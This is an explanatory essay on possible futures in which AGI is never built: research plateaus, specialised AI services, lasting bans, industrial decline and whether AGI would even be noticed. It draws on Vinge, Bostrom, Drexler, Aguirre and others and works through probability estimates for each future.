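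Confident talk about AGI can also backfire. Companies that announce that superintelligence is close and might escape human control impress investors but frighten voters. Sanders based his demand for a pause on the companies' own warnings and promises, then introduced a bill to ban the technology they predict.

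## Futures in which AGI is not built

If nobody ever builds AGI, at least one of the five conditions must have failed, and what the world looks like depends largely on which one. If research stalled below human level, people would still have today's AI systems and probably much better ones, but if industry collapsed, they might not have reliable electricity.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

*What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), the notes for a talk, is an early attempt to imagine futures without AGI. Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe, but he had a practical reason to take the alternatives seriously. He thought a singularity would make long-term planning impractical, so plans for more than fifty years ahead would matter mainly if it didn't happen.

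Vinge also gave a plausible reason the singularity might not happen, which is that programmers might never work out how to write the software. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of his talk, mentions huge software projects that had already failed at the FBI, the American tax service and air traffic control. Vinge explained how such failures could affect hardware. If nobody can write programs that make good use of faster chips, customers stop paying for them, manufacturers slow down, and research on new materials stagnates. Chips then stop improving even though physics would allow better ones. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around care homes and asking where the singularity was.

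Software has progressed better than that. Programs now learn from data to do much that no programmer knew how to code by hand, and chip factories can't keep up with demand. But if AI models stopped improving, AI companies would buy fewer chips, and the same feedback could still begin.

Vinge described three ways history might continue after attempts to build AGI fail. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation, and an afternoon of war sends humanity towards extinction. In "The Golden Age", the population settles at about three billion, and better-educated, longer-lived people keep civilisation going for tens of thousands of years. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation and people rebuild it, helped by archaeologists and salvagers of old software who recover lost tools. He thought this was the most probable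 of the three. Even in the Golden Age, he expected humanity to become something greater eventually, perhaps after 20,000 or 50,000 years.

### Bostrom's four kinds of future

Bostrom divides humanity's long-term prospects into extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau and a posthuman condition, by which he means a level of technology or wealth that radically changes human life. Extinction ends AI research for good. Collapse interrupts it or takes away its resources. A plateau could mean that research levels off or that people refuse to go further. A posthuman condition may not require AGI, because some routes to it are biological. Bostrom calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, and doctors might achieve that with specialised AI or none.

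He also collects estimates of extinction risk. The philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave it no better than a 50% chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Spread evenly over those periods, the risks are about 0.07% and 0.7% a year. If AGI has a constant 2.2% chance of being built each year, the rate that fits the 2026 expert panel, extinction would come first in about 3% of futures using Leslie's estimate and 24% using Rees's.

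Both results are probably too high. Bostrom lists superintelligent machines among the possible causes of extinction, but people killed by a superintelligence would already have built AGI. He also suspects that scholars who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it.

### What a wait until 2040 would show

Nobody would be around to observe extinction, but in any other future someone in 2040 could ask whether AGI was never coming or only late. The wait alone would tell her surprisingly little. Suppose that in 2026 she thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is beyond human reach, and that otherwise it has a 5% chance of arriving each year. If it is within reach, the chance of fourteen years without it is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. In 2040 she should therefore put the chance that it is out of reach at:

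0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.49) = 34%

If she had expected a 20% chance of AGI each year, the same fourteen-year wait would raise her figure to 85%. A wait that long would therefore be much stronger evidence to people who now expect AGI soon. But it would count as evidence only if researchers had kept trying to build AGI, so she would also have to find out whether they had.

### A plateau of uneven systems

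In this future, AI research continues but never produces a system with human-level general intelligence. AI systems in 2040 might prove theorems, write most software and diagnose rare diseases, but be unable to learn a new job by doing it or run a long project without supervision. People would work alongside them and check the results, and the AI industry could still be enormous.

Vinge had sketched something similar two years before the San Francisco talk. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he imagined an equilibrium in which simple hardware such as memory kept improving while other kinds levelled off. Programmers would mostly choose between searching through old software and reinventing it.

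Satisfied customers could help sustain a plateau, since a company profiting from uneven systems has less reason to gamble on a new method. But Bostrom argues that if people can manage the remaining steps one at a time, having many of them only causes delay. For the plateau to be permanent, the remaining problem would have to be something like building a hugely complex system that tolerates no errors, and that engineers can't develop by trial and error or from parts they can test separately.

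But developers build today's AI largely by trial and error, and a model can get many things wrong and still be useful. Bostrom also says that barriers would have to block every technology that leads to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, and he finds that unlikely. A plateau below AGI requires only that the routes to machine intelligence fail. It would end if any of them worked, and the new method could come from brain research or from the AI systems themselves.

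To tell a plateau from a delay, an observer would compare effort with results. If investors left in 2029 and progress stopped in 2030, lack of money would be the obvious explanation, and the money could return. If spending had risen throughout the 2030s and many unrelated methods had failed to produce the same abilities, a plateau would be much more believable. The observer still couldn't rule out a breakthrough in 2041, since neural networks had produced fairly modest results after decades of work by 2000, before their breakthroughs in the 2010s.

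### Specialised tools instead of a general mind

People might also stop short of AGI because they don't need it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, proposed an alternative he called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He pointed out that companies use AI to provide services such as translation. A translation system might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry and history, but it would use that knowledge only to translate.

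AI research also consists of tasks, so AI services could gradually automate it. One of these services would develop new services. Anyone who needed a new ability could order a system for it, and no single agent would have to improve itself or pursue its own goals. Drexler concludes that AGI agents would add no unique and substantial value.

Whether this is a future without AGI depends on how comprehensive the services become. Drexler (2019) says in his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* that "comprehensive" in CAIS serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI. A collection of services that could match capable people at most cognitive tasks, and develop any services it lacked, would be AGI on the definition used here. The collection would count as an alternative to AGI only if it were incomplete and people filled the gaps.

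Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI from being built. He thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he would allow very capable tools that lack at least one of these. Companies that combined all three would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm their systems caused even if they had been careful. Makers of more limited systems would be exempt. He would also cap the compute used to train or run a model. Developers could then still make plenty of money from tools, while the risk of lawsuits would make AGI a bad investment.

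Cost also favours specialisation. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that the most advanced general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose something cheaper that is good enough. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of Drexler's position, maintains that AI development has moved towards his view, because developers increasingly build systems from many components. But those components are often general models themselves. There is also a market for autonomy, since many people would pay for software that earned money without supervision.

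The biggest threat to this future is that somebody combines specialised AI tools into a general system. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One AI agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse them. A coordinating agent assigns the work and combines the results. None of the agents could produce the report alone. With enough different specialists, the group might match people across most cognitive tasks, an outcome they call "patchwork AGI". It could develop gradually, or appear suddenly if someone introduced a better coordinator.

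Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider coordinated agents a foreseeable route to AGI and argue that enlarging a single model is not the only way to get there. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) warns that, in a mathematical model of agents that take on different roles, better routing and clearer messages can be enough to start coordination across the whole group without any change to the agents. Inspectors who tested each agent separately would miss this coordination, so Aguirre's limits would be hard to enforce if regulators licensed tools one at a time.

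However, coordination alone doesn't guarantee generality. If every available service is bad at learning from experience, a thousand of them working together may be bad at it too. High costs of connecting agents would also slow the process, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

An observer in 2040 could test whether the existing AI services worked without people. If they kept handling new problems across many fields, AGI would already exist as a patchwork of services. If they failed, but engineers could make them work with a few months spent on coordinating them, only choice or law would be preventing AGI. If they failed however engineers arranged them, AI would have reached a technical plateau, regardless of what governments had intended.

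### A lasting prohibition

A ban on AGI has to hold every year, because a single successful violation would defeat it. If it has a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Yearly chance that the ban fails | Survives 14 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

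The table slightly understates how well bans could work, because governments might restore a failed ban before anyone finished building AGI. If they did so half the time, a 1% yearly chance of a ban failing would mean a 0.5% yearly chance of AGI, and the chance of a century without AGI would be 61%. The yearly risk could also fall as inspectors gained experience and a taboo developed, or rise as the technology got cheaper.

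Bostrom sees several obstacles to giving up a technology permanently. Enough people would have to want to give it up, even though development seems to have a momentum of its own. The decision would have to bind every country and underground group, and last for tens of thousands of years in the futures he considers. Enforcing it also couldn't transform human life as much as the forbidden technology would. A world government that watched everyone or controlled their motives might prevent AGI, but he doubts that life under it would still be an ordinary human condition.

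Such a government is also the best candidate for stability. Bostrom thinks a plateau could outlast a cycle of collapses because a very stable political system with much better surveillance than today's could choose to keep everything as it is. Aguirre hopes for a milder arrangement. Because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, he would have them build the limits into the hardware and let governments verify compliance through the supply chain.

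A fixed limit on compute would weaken over time as researchers learned to do more with the same chips. Efficiency would probably rise more slowly under a ban because fewer researchers would be working on it, but regulators would still have to keep lowering the limit. A war, a change of government or a secret project could also end the ban.

In 2040 nobody could judge such a ban by its age. The table shows that a ban with a 1% yearly risk of failure would probably last fourteen years, and so would one with a hundredth of that risk. The observer should have more confidence in a ban that had survived a hostile new government in a major country, or the discovery that someone was cheating, than in an untested one. She should also ask how close developers were to AGI when they stopped, since a country six months from finishing would be much more tempted to break the ban than one thirty years away.

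### Industrial decline

If declining energy supplies, war or environmental damage ruined the industries that AI depends on, research might end for lack of chips and electricity. Bostrom mentions the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies solve supply problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, infrastructure and armies, until further complexity uses more resources than it brings in. In his account, societies that can't scale back eventually collapse.

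Every past collapse was local, and other societies carried on. A global collapse would be different, but Bostrom finds it hard to think of one that people would survive but never recover from. Survivors would be seriously handicapped by the lack of the easily extracted coal and oil that powered the first industrial revolution, but they would have scrap metal, books and the knowledge that solar panels and computers are possible.

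Decline could still prevent AGI if civilisation fell again after each recovery, as in Vinge's Wheel of Time. Bostrom argues that such a cycle would almost certainly end eventually, because each round carries some chance of extinction and some chance of reaching a higher level of technology. If each recovered civilisation had a 10% chance of building AGI and a 5% chance of dying out, AGI would come first in two-thirds of cases, though it might take many thousands of years.

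Bostrom allows for an exception if the chance of a breakthrough shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next. If that chance started at 10% and halved with each cycle because the best ores and fuels were gone, the chance of AGI ever arriving would be only about 19%, even if humanity never went extinct. Vinge admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles, except that the worst could kill everyone.

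By 2040, an observer might not be able to tell a long decline from a bad depression. If energy supplies fell by 2% a year from now on, about three-quarters of today's supply would still be left. The observer could check whether anyone still made advanced chips and whether young engineers were learning how. Owners can reopen closed factories and rehire their staff after a depression, but in a long decline they would have sold the machines for scrap, and the people who understood them would be retiring without successors.

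### Whether anyone would notice the difference

People could recognise any of these futures only if they could tell whether AGI exists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AGI is not a distinct milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which people knew worked once it exploded, and which changed world politics at once. A company that announced AGI would have no such proof, and little would change the next day. Other businesses would still have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, which took decades with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect, if it has transformed the economy.

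If they are right, a plateau of very useful systems and the slow adoption of AGI could look the same in 2040. Historians might later disagree about whether AGI had arrived in 2031, in 2045 or not at all.

One reply is that people would notice the full replacement of human labour and would not mistake it for the use of clever tools. Aguirre says that the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence would allow digital systems to replace people wholesale. Companies could then operate without any staff, and pay for office work would fall towards the cost of running a machine.

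Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that machines haven't taken over. People did this with earlier technologies, but it requires such tasks to exist. A system that could learn any new cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person would soon take over those tasks too, leaving people with physical work and jobs in which customers want a human. If machines replaced people in all other jobs, that would be good evidence that AGI had arrived. If people still held some of those jobs, that would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because high prices, laws or habit could keep people in jobs that machines could already do.
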